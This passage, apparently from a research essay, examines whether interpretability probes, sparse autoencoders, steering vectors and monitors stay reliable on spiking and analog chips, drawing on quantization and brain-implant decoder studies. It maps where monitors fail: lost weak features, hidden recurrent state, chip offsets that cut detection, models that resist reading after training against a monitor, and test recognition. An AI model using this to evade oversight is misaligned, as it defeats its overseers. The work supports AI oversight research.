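The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and $c_t$ is new content computed from the current token. The numbers in $f_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state remains. They act like the leak factor $\beta$ of a spiking neuron, except that the model adjusts them for each token. The neurons exchange integers instead of all-or-nothing spikes.

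The implementation uses fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is stored as an integer with a fixed number of binary places. With 12 binary places, the smallest positive number is about 0.00024. A constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero would have become zero, so the researchers raised it to 0.001. They also replaced a smooth S-shaped function with a table of eight values joined by straight lines.

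In GPU simulations with the larger constant, 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations preserved accuracy, but 8-bit activations lowered it by 10.7%. Abreu and colleagues report that the chip implementation closely matches the simulation. An overseer could therefore train a probe or sparse autoencoder on the GPU version and expect it to work on the chip with little or no adjustment.

The full model has 24 blocks, each on its own chip, and passes one vector of 1,024 numbers from each chip to the next. That vector is the obvious place to attach a probe, sparse autoencoder or steering vector. But the recurrent state stays inside the chips, so someone who intercepted only these vectors would not see it directly. The Qwen 3.5 result suggests this state could matter.

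Loihi 2 is digital, so this model avoids the noise that affects language models on analog arrays, and its state should be comparable between runs and chips. The model's weights stay fixed while it generates text, and the GPU version can supply gradients. Whether an overseer could read and write the state quickly enough depends on access to the chip.

The model is also too weak to be of much use for studying deception. It averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a 500-million-parameter Qwen model.

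### What coarse rounding does to the tools

Spike counts and fixed-point numbers are both forms of quantization, which means representing numbers with fewer possible values. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values and a 4-bit integer has 16. Companies often quantize ordinary models to save memory, so there is direct evidence about how quantization affects interpretability tools.

Sparse autoencoders can lose many features when a model's weights are rounded. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied autoencoders trained on two full-precision models to versions of those models with rounded weights, without changing the autoencoders. A feature "survived" if its activity on the same text correlated above 0.9 with its original activity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

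| Bits per weight | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than before even though almost a fifth of its features had failed the test, so ordinary performance checks would have missed this damage. Counting dead neurons can also miss such damage, since *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds that 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models have about as many dead neurons as the originals.

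At 6 bits, every Gemma feature that failed still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with its original activity, so these features were degraded but not lost. At 4 bits, the model itself had deteriorated badly. Duan used the simplest rounding method, and more careful methods might preserve more features. Training a new autoencoder on the rounded model might also help, but Duan kept the old one to measure exactly what changed.

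Features that never activated strongly were the least likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This would be a problem for oversight if the sign of a hidden goal were a weakly activating feature.

For steering vectors, one has to separate the effect of rounding from ordinary estimation error. Researchers compute a steering vector from a limited set of prompts, so two halves of the set give slightly different vectors even in the same model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how closely two such estimates should agree:

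$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The number of prompts of each kind is $n$, and each vector has $d$ dimensions. The number $\rho$ is the distance between the two group averages, divided by the typical spread within a group along one dimension. For the refusal direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 89 prompts of each kind, the expected cosine was 0.982.

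Varshney then rounded the weights and computed the refusal direction again from the same prompts. At 8 bits its cosine with the original was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement. The cosine can exceed 0.982 because both versions used the same prompts and so shared most of the estimation error. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.9647, below the 0.9803 between two estimates made within the 4-bit model, each from half the prompts. The gap was about three times the spread of those split-half results, so the direction had rotated by more than estimation error explains.

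A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees, so the old steering vector would still push about 96% as far along the new direction as a newly computed one. However, similar directions don't guarantee similar behavior. Varshney cites a study by Kadadekar in which 4-bit rounding lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up, and probes were poor at detecting the damage.

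Probes seem to tolerate rounding better when judged by how well they rank examples. Duan's study of activation monitors, which Varshney cites, covered 840 combinations and found median changes in AUROC of only −0.002 to −0.006. But AUROC doesn't change when every score shifts equally. In a simulation by Varshney, such a shift reduced accuracy at the old alarm threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, and moving the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, moving the threshold recovered only 17 to 37% of the loss. An operator who moves a monitor to a new chip would therefore have to compare the scores as well as the rankings.

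Neither Duan's feature experiment nor Varshney's refusal experiment directly estimates the damage from spike coding, because both round weights, while spike counts round activations. The error in a rounded weight is the same for every input, whereas the error in a rounded activation changes with the input and may partly cancel when a probe adds up thousands of neurons.

### Direction and magnitude

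*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, June 2026) gives another reason to think probes could tolerate spike counts. Aparin and Gaintseva separated each activation vector into its direction and its length, then trained one probe on the whole vector, one on the direction alone and one on the length alone. Across seven transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the direction-only probes nearly matched the whole-vector probes, while the length-only probes performed close to chance. The tests covered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, so they don't show whether deception follows the same pattern.

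SpikingBrain divides each activation vector by a single number, its adaptive threshold, and rounds the result to get spike counts. The division changes the vector's length but not its direction. If the activations followed a bell curve and $k$ were 2, rounding would change the direction by about 7 degrees. Recording the spike counts without the threshold might therefore lose little of the information a probe needs.

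This shortcut would be riskier with SpikingBrain2.0, where each group of 128 activations has its own threshold. If two groups have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, a count of 3 represents an activation of 0.3 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Ignoring the thresholds would stretch some parts of the vector relative to others and change its direction. A monitor for this model should record the thresholds as well as the counts.

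The length of activation vectors matters for steering. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations strongly toward a concept, making the vectors 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. They suggest that a strongly steered vector of fixed length has less room for other information. A spike-count model might lose more of that information, because a large steering vector raises the adaptive threshold and could make weaker activations round to zero.

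### Conversion and training from the start

Conversion helps overseers because they may already have studied the original transformer, and they can run both models on the same prompt and compare their activations. If the residual stream keeps its width, the old tools can at least be applied to the converted model. They still need testing because conversion involves a lot of further training, and according to Varshney, Duan's study of monitors found that fine-tuning harmed probes much more than rounding did. Testing Qwen's old probes on SpikingBrain alongside newly fitted ones would be an informative experiment that needs few resources.

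Conversion also prevents SpikingBrain from developing its own timing code. Each of its spike trains represents an integer in a code that its designers chose, so an observer who knows the code can recover the integer exactly.

When a model is trained with spikes from the start, overseers have no original model to compare it with and must fit every tool from scratch. The results on Mamba and RWKV suggest that this can work on an unfamiliar architecture, but those models have a residual stream and their layers exchange continuous numbers. The results therefore provide little evidence about a network whose layers exchange only spikes and which may have learned to use spike timing.

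One reason to expect conversion to remain common is that conventional spiking neurons are hard to train at large scale. Pan and colleagues explain in the SpikingBrain2.0 paper that the neurons' step-by-step dynamics suit GPUs poorly and their all-or-nothing signals carry little precision. Both SpikingBrain models therefore use simplified neurons without a leak. NeuronSpark shows that a model can also be trained on spikes from the start, though it too has a continuous residual stream.

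## Evidence from reading and stimulating living neurons

A brain is in some ways harder to read than a chip. Its neurons communicate mainly by spikes, respond differently to the same input each time, and change their connections as the person learns. Researchers also typically record from only a few hundred electrodes, while a human brain has 86 billion neurons. Even so, paralyzed people now use brain-computer interfaces every day. These devices record spikes and use a decoder to translate them into commands, such as cursor movements. For movement, the decoder is often a weighted sum of spike counts, which is the same thing as a linear probe.

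### Reading movement and speech

Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023), in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, trained six monkeys to grasp, reach and twist their wrists while 96 electrodes recorded from each animal's motor cortex. A linear decoder then predicted hand movement or muscle activity from the recorded firing. On data from the day of training, it reached an R² of about 0.72. (R² is the share of variation that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.)

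Scores for paralyzed people are lower. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the median R² for one man's cursor decoder was 0.39 within a session. This isn't really comparable with the earlier figure, because the man could not move his hand and the researchers had to score the decoder against the direction from the cursor to its target. He could see the cursor and correct it, which makes a mediocre decoder usable.

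Decoding speech takes more than a linear decoder. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by a man with ALS. When he tries to speak, a transformer converts his neural activity into probable speech sounds, and language models use these to select words. When he read prompted sentences, the system got more than 99% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In nearly two years of everyday use, he rated 92% of 183,060 sentences at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself.

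That transformer received spike counts and signal power from 256 electrodes in 20-millisecond bins, smoothed over roughly 40 milliseconds. These counts preserve the rhythm of speech but blur finer timing, so the decoder evidently did not need precise spike times. *Spiking Neural Network Decoders of Finger Forces from High-Density Intramuscular Microelectrode Arrays* (2025) compares exact spike times with spike counts more directly, using spikes recorded in muscles. Spiking networks given exact spike times predicted finger forces about as well as linear regression on counts in 80-millisecond windows.

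Precise timing matters elsewhere in the nervous system. A barn owl locates sounds by microsecond differences in when they reach its two ears, and counting each ear's spikes over 80 milliseconds would miss those differences. But the owl's brain has neurons that fire most when spikes from both ears arrive together, so a count-based decoder could read the sound's direction from those neurons, much as it could read the firing order of neurons A and B from the next layer in the earlier example.

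An overseer would most like to read what a system represents but doesn't say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports decoding sentences that three people only imagined saying. The word error rate was 14 to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary in the two people tested. The participants were deliberately producing inner speech for the decoder, so the result doesn't show that a decoder can read a thought someone wants to hide.

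### Why decoders stop working

Ma and colleagues' decoders performed worse on later days in every monkey and every task, sometimes substantially worse within a few days. Wilson and colleagues examined 73 sessions over five years and found that median decoding R² for their participant fell from 0.39 to 0.21 after one to two weeks. They distinguish two causes of this decline.

The first is a *baseline shift*, in which neurons fire more or less overall but still respond to the same directions. In one example, an old decoder scored −0.21 on new data, and correcting the average firing rates raised this to 0.23. The second is a *tuning change*, in which neurons start to prefer different directions or respond more or less strongly. In one such case, the old decoder scored −0.016 even with corrected averages, while a newly fitted one scored 0.53.

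These correspond to the constant and activation-dependent errors that a chip can introduce, of which only the second may require a new probe.

Much of the trouble with recording from brains, however, comes from the electrodes. They move, degrade and lose contact with neurons, so "channel 12" may record a different cell next week. Chips don't have this problem, because a working readout of neuron 12 always reports the activity of neuron 12. The relevant question for chips is therefore how much the neurons themselves change.

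Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, followed the same neurons for days to weeks while rats performed a practiced sequence of lever presses. The neurons' activity stayed very similar, and small changes in the rats' movements could explain the slight drift. This suggests that a probe on a chip with a settled task and fixed weights could keep working much longer than the decoders of Ma and colleagues.

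Results from other brain areas are less reassuring. In *Volatile working memory representations crystallize with practice* (2024), only about 1 to 10% of neurons in expert mice, depending on the phase of a memory task, kept their selectivity over three consecutive days. The encoding of different variables can also drift at different speeds within one area. In *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (2024), a classifier could still identify a mouse's environment after five days, but its accuracy for the mouse's choice of movement was close to chance by the third day. On a chip that learns during use, a working probe for one concept would therefore be poor evidence that the probe for another still worked.

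### Recalibration and alignment

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the decoder, often daily. Card and colleagues' participant spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day calibrating a linear cursor decoder, and a recurrent network reduced this to 9.2 minutes. The speech decoder needed at most 20 prompted sentences each morning and kept adjusting itself in the background. As part of this adjustment, it learned a new vector for each day and added it to its inputs to correct for daily changes.

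An operator also needs to know when recalibration is due. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (2024) presents a measure of how far neural activity has moved from its original pattern. It doesn't require knowing what the user intended, yet it correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 in one person and 0.72 in another. Operators could use a similar measure to detect when a chip's activations have moved away from a monitor's training data.

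Instead of refitting the decoder, one can transform the new activity so that the old decoder works again. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, did this with monkeys that made the same reaching movements for up to two years. They first compressed the activity of roughly 100 neurons into a few shared patterns, 10 in the case of primary motor cortex. This gave a matrix $X_0$ for the first day and $X_k$ for a later one, with a row for each moment and a column for each pattern. They then searched for matrices $A$ and $B$ that made the two recordings as correlated as possible:

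$$X_0 A \approx X_k B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X_k B A^{-1} \approx X_0$$

Suppose moving left originally produced the pattern $(1, 0)$ and moving up produced $(0, 1)$, but these patterns later changed to $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The old decoder would classify left as up. Rotating the new patterns 90 degrees clockwise corrects both movements without changing the decoder. In the monkeys, decoders with aligned inputs performed almost as well as decoders fitted on the same day.

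Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, repeated the analysis with two paralyzed people who imagined reaching for targets over 1,106 and 871 days:

| Recording site | Targets | Chance | Decoder used on another day | Same, after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, anterior intraparietal area | 4 | 25% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
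| Person 1, Brodmann area 5 | 4 | 25% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| Person 2, parietal junction | 8 | 12.5% | 25.5% | 45.8% |

Ma and colleagues point out that this kind of alignment needs stretches of activity from both days in which the person does the same thing at the same pace, and these are rare in daily life. This is hardly a problem for a chip, because an operator can replay the same thousand prompts whenever necessary and match the recordings token by token. The operator can also align one chip with another. This should be easier than aligning two brains, and *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) reports success in aligning activity even from different monkeys.

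Jensen and colleagues simulated networks whose individual neurons changed their activity while the output stayed the same, and the patterns still matched after alignment. Alignment could therefore restore a probe that reads a whole layer, but an auditor's labels for single neurons could become wrong.

Small errors can also build up when each day's data are aligned to the previous day's. Wilson and colleagues simulated two months of cursor use with this kind of alignment, using a method that doesn't need matched movements. By day 60, accumulated errors made the simulated user take about twice as long to reach a target as with a decoder recalibrated on known targets. The team's own method guesses which target the user was aiming for and retrains the decoder on those guesses. It matched the recalibrated decoder in the simulation and outperformed alignment during a month of tests with a real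 user.

That method benefits from a cooperative user, who steers the cursor back toward the target when the decoder gets it wrong and so shows what the decoder should have produced. The brain may also adapt to the decoder. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (2009) describes neurons that settled into a stable pattern suited to a fixed linear decoder. Learning occurred even when the researchers shuffled the decoder's weights. An AI model is under no comparable pressure to become easier to read, and training it against a monitor could make it harder to read. Monitors would therefore probably hold up less well on a chip that learns than the long-term success of brain-computer interfaces suggests.

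### Stimulation as steering

Researchers can also change the brain's activity. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They placed an electrode in a visual area where neighboring neurons respond most to the same direction of motion, identified that direction, and passed a small current while the monkeys watched the dots. The current made the monkeys choose that direction more often.

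This closely resembles adding a steering vector, and it shows that steering can work in a noisy spiking system even with a crude tool. The current drove a whole cluster of neurons at once and imposed its own timing on them. But the experiment relied on related neurons being next to each other. A trained network on a chip may scatter them, and the operator would then need to address neurons individually. In animals, optogenetics offers more selective control by making chosen types of neurons respond to light.

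Stimulation is also a medical treatment. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) contrasts speech implants, which only record neural activity, with deep brain stimulators and sensory implants, which stimulate neurons. Clinicians adjust a deep brain stimulator largely by watching the patient's symptoms and side effects. Users of steering vectors choose the strength $\alpha$ in much the same way, and finding the right setting doesn't explain why the intervention works in either case.

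### The microprocessor that neuroscience could not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked how much such methods reveal about a system engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it booted three video games. They could record all 3,510 transistors without noise and disable any of them, which is far better access than any neuroscientist has to a brain.

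Disabling transistors one at a time showed that 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, that the other games did not need in the same way. Other transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Compressing all the activity into six patterns revealed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but not how it processes information.

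An overseer could make either of the first two mistakes, by removing a unit without checking what else breaks or by trusting a probe that reads a signal with no role in lying.

Critics doubt that the failure reveals much about brains. Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", partly because a microprocessor runs separate software, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, extends this argument to trained networks. Engineers design a computer's levels to be independent, so a transistor's activity has little to do with the game on the screen. Learning adjusts a brain or neural network gradually and as a whole, which ties its internal activity more closely to the outside world. That would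 explain why researchers find interpretable units in language models and can use them to steer the models.

The reply is persuasive for trained spiking networks, as long as the observer records at the right level. SpiNNaker2 simulates its neurons in software on ordinary processor cores. Recording the cores' transistors would repeat Jonas and Kording's experiment, but recording the simulated membrane potentials and spikes would not. On a mixed-signal chip, each neuron is a physical circuit, so the transistor and neuron levels are much closer together.

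The reply also concedes that finding and steering variables is not a full mechanistic explanation. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), another response to Jonas and Kording, requires a summary that is both concise and faithful to how the system computes its output, and no decoder described here provides one.

### Sparse autoencoders on models of neural data

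Sparse autoencoders have been used in neuroscience indirectly. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) trained one on the internal vectors of a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing from activity in its visual cortex. The autoencoder rewrote each 64-number vector using 192 features. In the best version, only the 20 strongest features were active at a time.

The features were more selective than the original units. A typical feature responded to 40% of the combinations of stripe direction and flicker speed shown to the mice, while a typical unit responded to 90%. Removing the features linked to a variable made the transformer worse at predicting that variable. Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy on stripe direction and flicker speed from about 45% to a little over 40%, which Freeman and colleagues describe as preserving performance.

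The experiment applied the autoencoder to an ordinary transformer rather than to the neurons, and the transformer's input was calcium imaging, a slow fluorescent signal that follows spikes only indirectly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about autoencoders on spiking hardware. It does suggest that when a chip's raw activity is awkward to analyze, researchers could train a transformer to decode the chip and then interpret the transformer. This workaround has the same weakness as explaining a non-spiking copy of a spiking network.

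An overseer who only needs an alarm may not need that explanation. Card and colleagues' participant held a full-time job with the help of a decoder that nobody could derive from a theory of how the brain produces speech. The decoder did need regular recalibration, for which the researchers used sentences whose wording they knew. The equivalent for a lie detector would be a set of statements that the model is known to believe or disbelieve. If the model's weights are fixed, the operator can reuse the original set, but if the model keeps learning, its beliefs may change and make the old labels wrong.

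## Measured variation between runs and between chips

Brain decoders go out of date because electrodes move and neurons change. A chip's activations can also vary slightly between runs on the same input, and two chips loaded with the same model may differ permanently. A monitor fitted on one machine works on another only if these differences shift its scores by much less than the gap between harmless and harmful scores. GPUs also vary a little, so they are the baseline for judging other hardware.

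### Variation on GPUs

A computer rounds after every floating-point addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a GPU processes several users' requests together in a batch and splits up long sums in a way that depends on the batch's size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests are in the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from true run-to-run variation, where the same input in the same batch gives different results. That happens when parallel threads add numbers in no fixed order, which is uncommon in current language-model inference.

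A tiny numerical difference can change one token, after which the two texts diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how far this goes. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes the results, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The length of the output varied by up to 9,000 tokens. (AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9% is about three of them.)

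These figures make the differences inside the model look larger than they are. If two GPUs process the same fixed text, no token can change, and each rounding in the common 16-bit format BF16 alters a number by at most 0.4%. Engineers can also remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch, though matrix multiplication is about 20% slower. The newer method ReproFuse gives identical bits even on different GPU designs. Analog chips have no equivalent method, because their errors come from the devices themselves.

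### Sources of error in analog chips

*Programming error* arises because a chip can't set a conductance exactly. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) puts the error of existing devices at 1 to 10% of the intended value. The most detailed measurements come from a later IBM chip, described in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022). Each of the chip's 64 cores stores 256 by 256 weights in phase-change memory, which uses a material whose conductance depends on its physical state.

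Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, give a formula fitted to that chip. Let $r$ be the size of a weight divided by the largest weight in its column. The standard deviation of the programming error, as a share of the largest weight, is

$$0.014 + 0.224r - 0.72r^2 + 0.952r^3 \quad \text{for } r \le 0.292$$

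$$0.012 + 0.245r - 0.54r^2 + 0.40r^3 \quad \text{for } r > 0.292$$

At $r = 0.5$ this gives 0.05, so the typical error is a tenth of the weight. At $r = 0.1$ it gives 0.03, almost a third of the weight. Small weights therefore have the largest relative errors.

*Read noise* is a fluctuation in the current through a device whose stored value hasn't changed, so it differs from one run to the next. *Thermal noise* comes from the random motion of electrons and also affects the wires and amplifiers. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) sets the random noise at an array's output to roughly one step of an 8-bit converter, or 0.4% of its range.

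Heat makes this variation worse. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a noise model fitted to chip measurements, in which the overall noise level rises from 0.10 at 25°C to 0.50 at 125°C. Thermal noise in the strict sense grows only with the square root of absolute temperature, about 16% over that range, so most of the increase must have other causes.

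*Drift* changes the stored weights after programming. In phase-change memory, conductance falls with time $t$ as

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

If the exponent $\nu$ averages 0.05, the average conductance falls by 36% between one hour and one year after programming, and the operator can compensate by multiplying the outputs by 1.57. But Le Gallo and colleagues report that $\nu$ varies from device to device, so after this correction a weight with an exponent of 0.04 is about 10% too strong and one with 0.06 is about 9% too weak. The multiplication also increases the read noise by 57%.

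In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, BERT, a small language transformer with no special training to tolerate noise, made errors on 14.6% of a paraphrase test when it ran digitally. Its error rate rose to 22.9% one hour after the weights were programmed onto analog arrays, and to 28.0% after a year.

*Converter error* arises when the chip turns digital inputs into analog signals and the results back into digital numbers. Converters round values and clip those outside their range. The same signal always produces the same error. This is also the easiest kind of error to control. In Chowdhury and colleagues' simulations, well-calibrated 8-bit converters around the expert layers of two language models lowered average accuracy by only 0.25 and 0.7 points.

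Rasch and colleagues estimate the combined error of one matrix multiplication at about 15% of the length of the output vector, similar to the error from 4-bit rounding. On a physical chip, Le Gallo and colleagues measured precision equivalent to 3-bit weights when one device stored each weight, and to between 3 and 4 bits when two devices did. This range is worrying for sparse autoencoders because Duan found that only 12 to 15% of features survived 4-bit rounding of the weights. The comparison is rough, because two errors of the same size can damage different features.

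### Errors that averaging can and can't remove

A simple equation covers most of these effects:

$$y = (W + \Delta W)x + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $W$ contains the intended weights. $\Delta W$ is the difference between the intended weights and those on the chip, caused by programming error and uneven drift. The random error $\varepsilon$ changes with every run. Averaging the outputs of $n$ runs divides the typical size of $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging does not reduce $\Delta W x$, because the chip uses the same wrong weights in each run. Another chip has a different $\Delta W$.

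Le Gallo and colleagues separated the error caused by wrong weights from the rest of the error. They sent 2,048 random inputs to each core, estimated the weights that best fit the outputs, and counted any error those weights didn't account for as the remainder. With one device per weight, almost all the error came from wrong weights. With two devices, the weights were more accurate and the remainder became noticeable. Some of the remainder also recurs whenever the same input does, because it comes from voltage losses along the wires and converter distortions. Averaging repeated runs therefore removes only a small part of the error on this chip.

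The measurements compare 64 cores on a single chip. Variation between chips is presumably at least as large as variation between these cores.

### A monitor on a noisy chip

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless text have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful text have mean 4 and the same standard deviation. An alarm threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 95% detection. Independent run-to-run noise with standard deviation 0.5 raises both standard deviations to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.12$. A lasting offset of −0.5 lowers both means by 0.5.

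| Condition | Threshold | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardware error | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Run-to-run noise of 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.9% | 93% |
| Same noise, average of four runs | 2.33 | 1.2% | 95% |
| Same noise, one run, higher threshold | 2.60 | 1% | 89% |
| Chip offset of −0.5 | 2.33 | 0.2% | 88% |
| Same offset, lower threshold | 1.83 | 1% | 95% |
| Chip offset of −1 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 75% |

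The uncorrected offset reduces detection more than the noise does. But moving the threshold helps much more against an offset than against noise, as in Varshney's simulation.

Operators might not notice the offset, because a chip that scores everything too low raises fewer false alarms and so looks unusually good. If offsets across a fleet had a standard deviation of 0.5, about one chip in 40 would have an offset of −1 or lower and would miss at least a quarter of harmful texts.

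A real weight error $\Delta W$ changes the score of a probe that reads the output with weights $w$ by $w \cdot \Delta W x$, which depends on the input $x$ and so isn't a pure offset. The more similar the inputs are, the more of this change they share. If the weight errors are independent and equally large, and any two input vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, then a share $c$ of the error's variance acts as an offset. If the total error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $c = 0.8$, the offset has a standard deviation of 0.45, and a new threshold removes it. The rest, about 0.22, varies between inputs but is the same each time a given input returns, and only refitting the probe could reduce it.

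### Activation patching on a noisy chip

Suppose a patch has a true effect $\Delta$ on the output, and the output varies between identical runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between a patched and an unpatched run has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the average difference over $n$ pairs has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To make the effect three times as large as the standard error, the experimenter needs

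$$\Delta \ge 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 18\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Five pairs are enough if the noise is half the size of the effect, but 72 are needed if it is twice the size. On a GPU with fixed batching, $\sigma$ is practically zero, so one pair is enough.

Searching a model for important components by testing 1,000 of them would take 72,000 pairs, or 144,000 runs. Measuring the unpatched output very precisely once and reusing it would save almost three quarters of these runs, because each component would then need only 36 patched runs. About three of the 1,000 components would still exceed a cutoff of three standard errors through noise alone, so the experimenter should repeat any positive results.

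The lasting error $\Delta W$ is less of a problem when both runs are on the same chip, because they use the same weights. The patching result is then correct for the network on that chip, which may differ slightly from the intended network. This advantage disappears if the copied activations come from another chip or from a GPU.

### Language models on analog arrays

Most studies of language models on analog hardware simulate the chip, usually with only the model's weights in analog form. Feng, Zhou and colleagues also simulated an analog attention cache, which stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token. They based the noise on measurements from hundreds of chips. Average perplexity over nine models rose from 11.1 to 33.9.

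Noise in the first tokens did the most harm. Transformers tend to direct spare attention to the first token regardless of the text, so an error there affects all later tokens. The most recent tokens were also sensitive, while noise in the middle of the text had little effect. Keeping the first 8 and the latest 120 tokens in digital memory brought average perplexity back to 11.95. In one example, noise reduced the cosine similarity between the model's attention map and its noise-free version from 1 to 0.52, and the digital memory restored it to 0.93.

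The tolerance of the middle tokens is less reassuring for oversight than for text quality. Perplexity averages over many predictions, most of which don't depend on any particular earlier sentence. But the model might recognize that it is being tested from one line in the middle of a long document.

Noise in the weights alone also distorts attention. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) simulated small image transformers and compared their attention with that of noise-free copies. Attention changed little in the first eight of twelve blocks but increasingly in the last four, as errors from earlier blocks accumulated. Across noise settings, the average change in attention had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy. If language models follow the same pattern, a probe in an early layer would need less correction than one near the output.

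Chowdhury and colleagues simulated mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Parts that process every token turned out to be far more sensitive than the experts. In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, attention accounts for 3.9% of the parameters. Putting only attention on analog arrays did more harm than doing so with experts that make up 81.5% of the model. They therefore propose a mixed system, with attention and the most sensitive experts on digital hardware:

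| Part of OLMoE on digital hardware | Accuracy, measured chip noise | Accuracy, 2.5 times that noise | Tokens per watt-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 63.2% | 10.6 |
| Attention and output layer, plus a quarter of the experts | 62.5% | 59.6% | 36 |
| Attention and output layer | 62.0% | 56.7% | 124 |
| None | 61.1% | 49.7% | 23,949 |

A mixed system would suit an overseer, who could record activations in the digital parts, although errors from the analog experts would still reach those parts. By these estimates, a system with just 5% of its parameters kept digital is less than 1% as energy-efficient as a fully analog one but generates text about 65 times faster. A company's choice might depend on whether it cares more about energy or speed.

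Mixture-of-experts models carry a further risk for monitors. The router makes a discrete choice of experts, so a small error in its scores can send a token to a different expert and change the activations abruptly. *ROMER* (2026) replaces some experts and recalibrates the router to make such models more robust.

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on silicon. The experiments used 16 analog chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips performed the matrix multiplications of the attention and MLP layers, and digital hardware did everything else. The procedure also relied on a noise model fitted to the chips, so the results are hybrid, and no complete language model ran on the analog hardware.

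The experiment compared ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. On school mathematics problems, the score of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, fell from 70.2% to 62.8% with 256 steps. Its relative loss was 40% with 64 steps and 4% with 512, but 512 steps used nearly eight times as much energy as 64.

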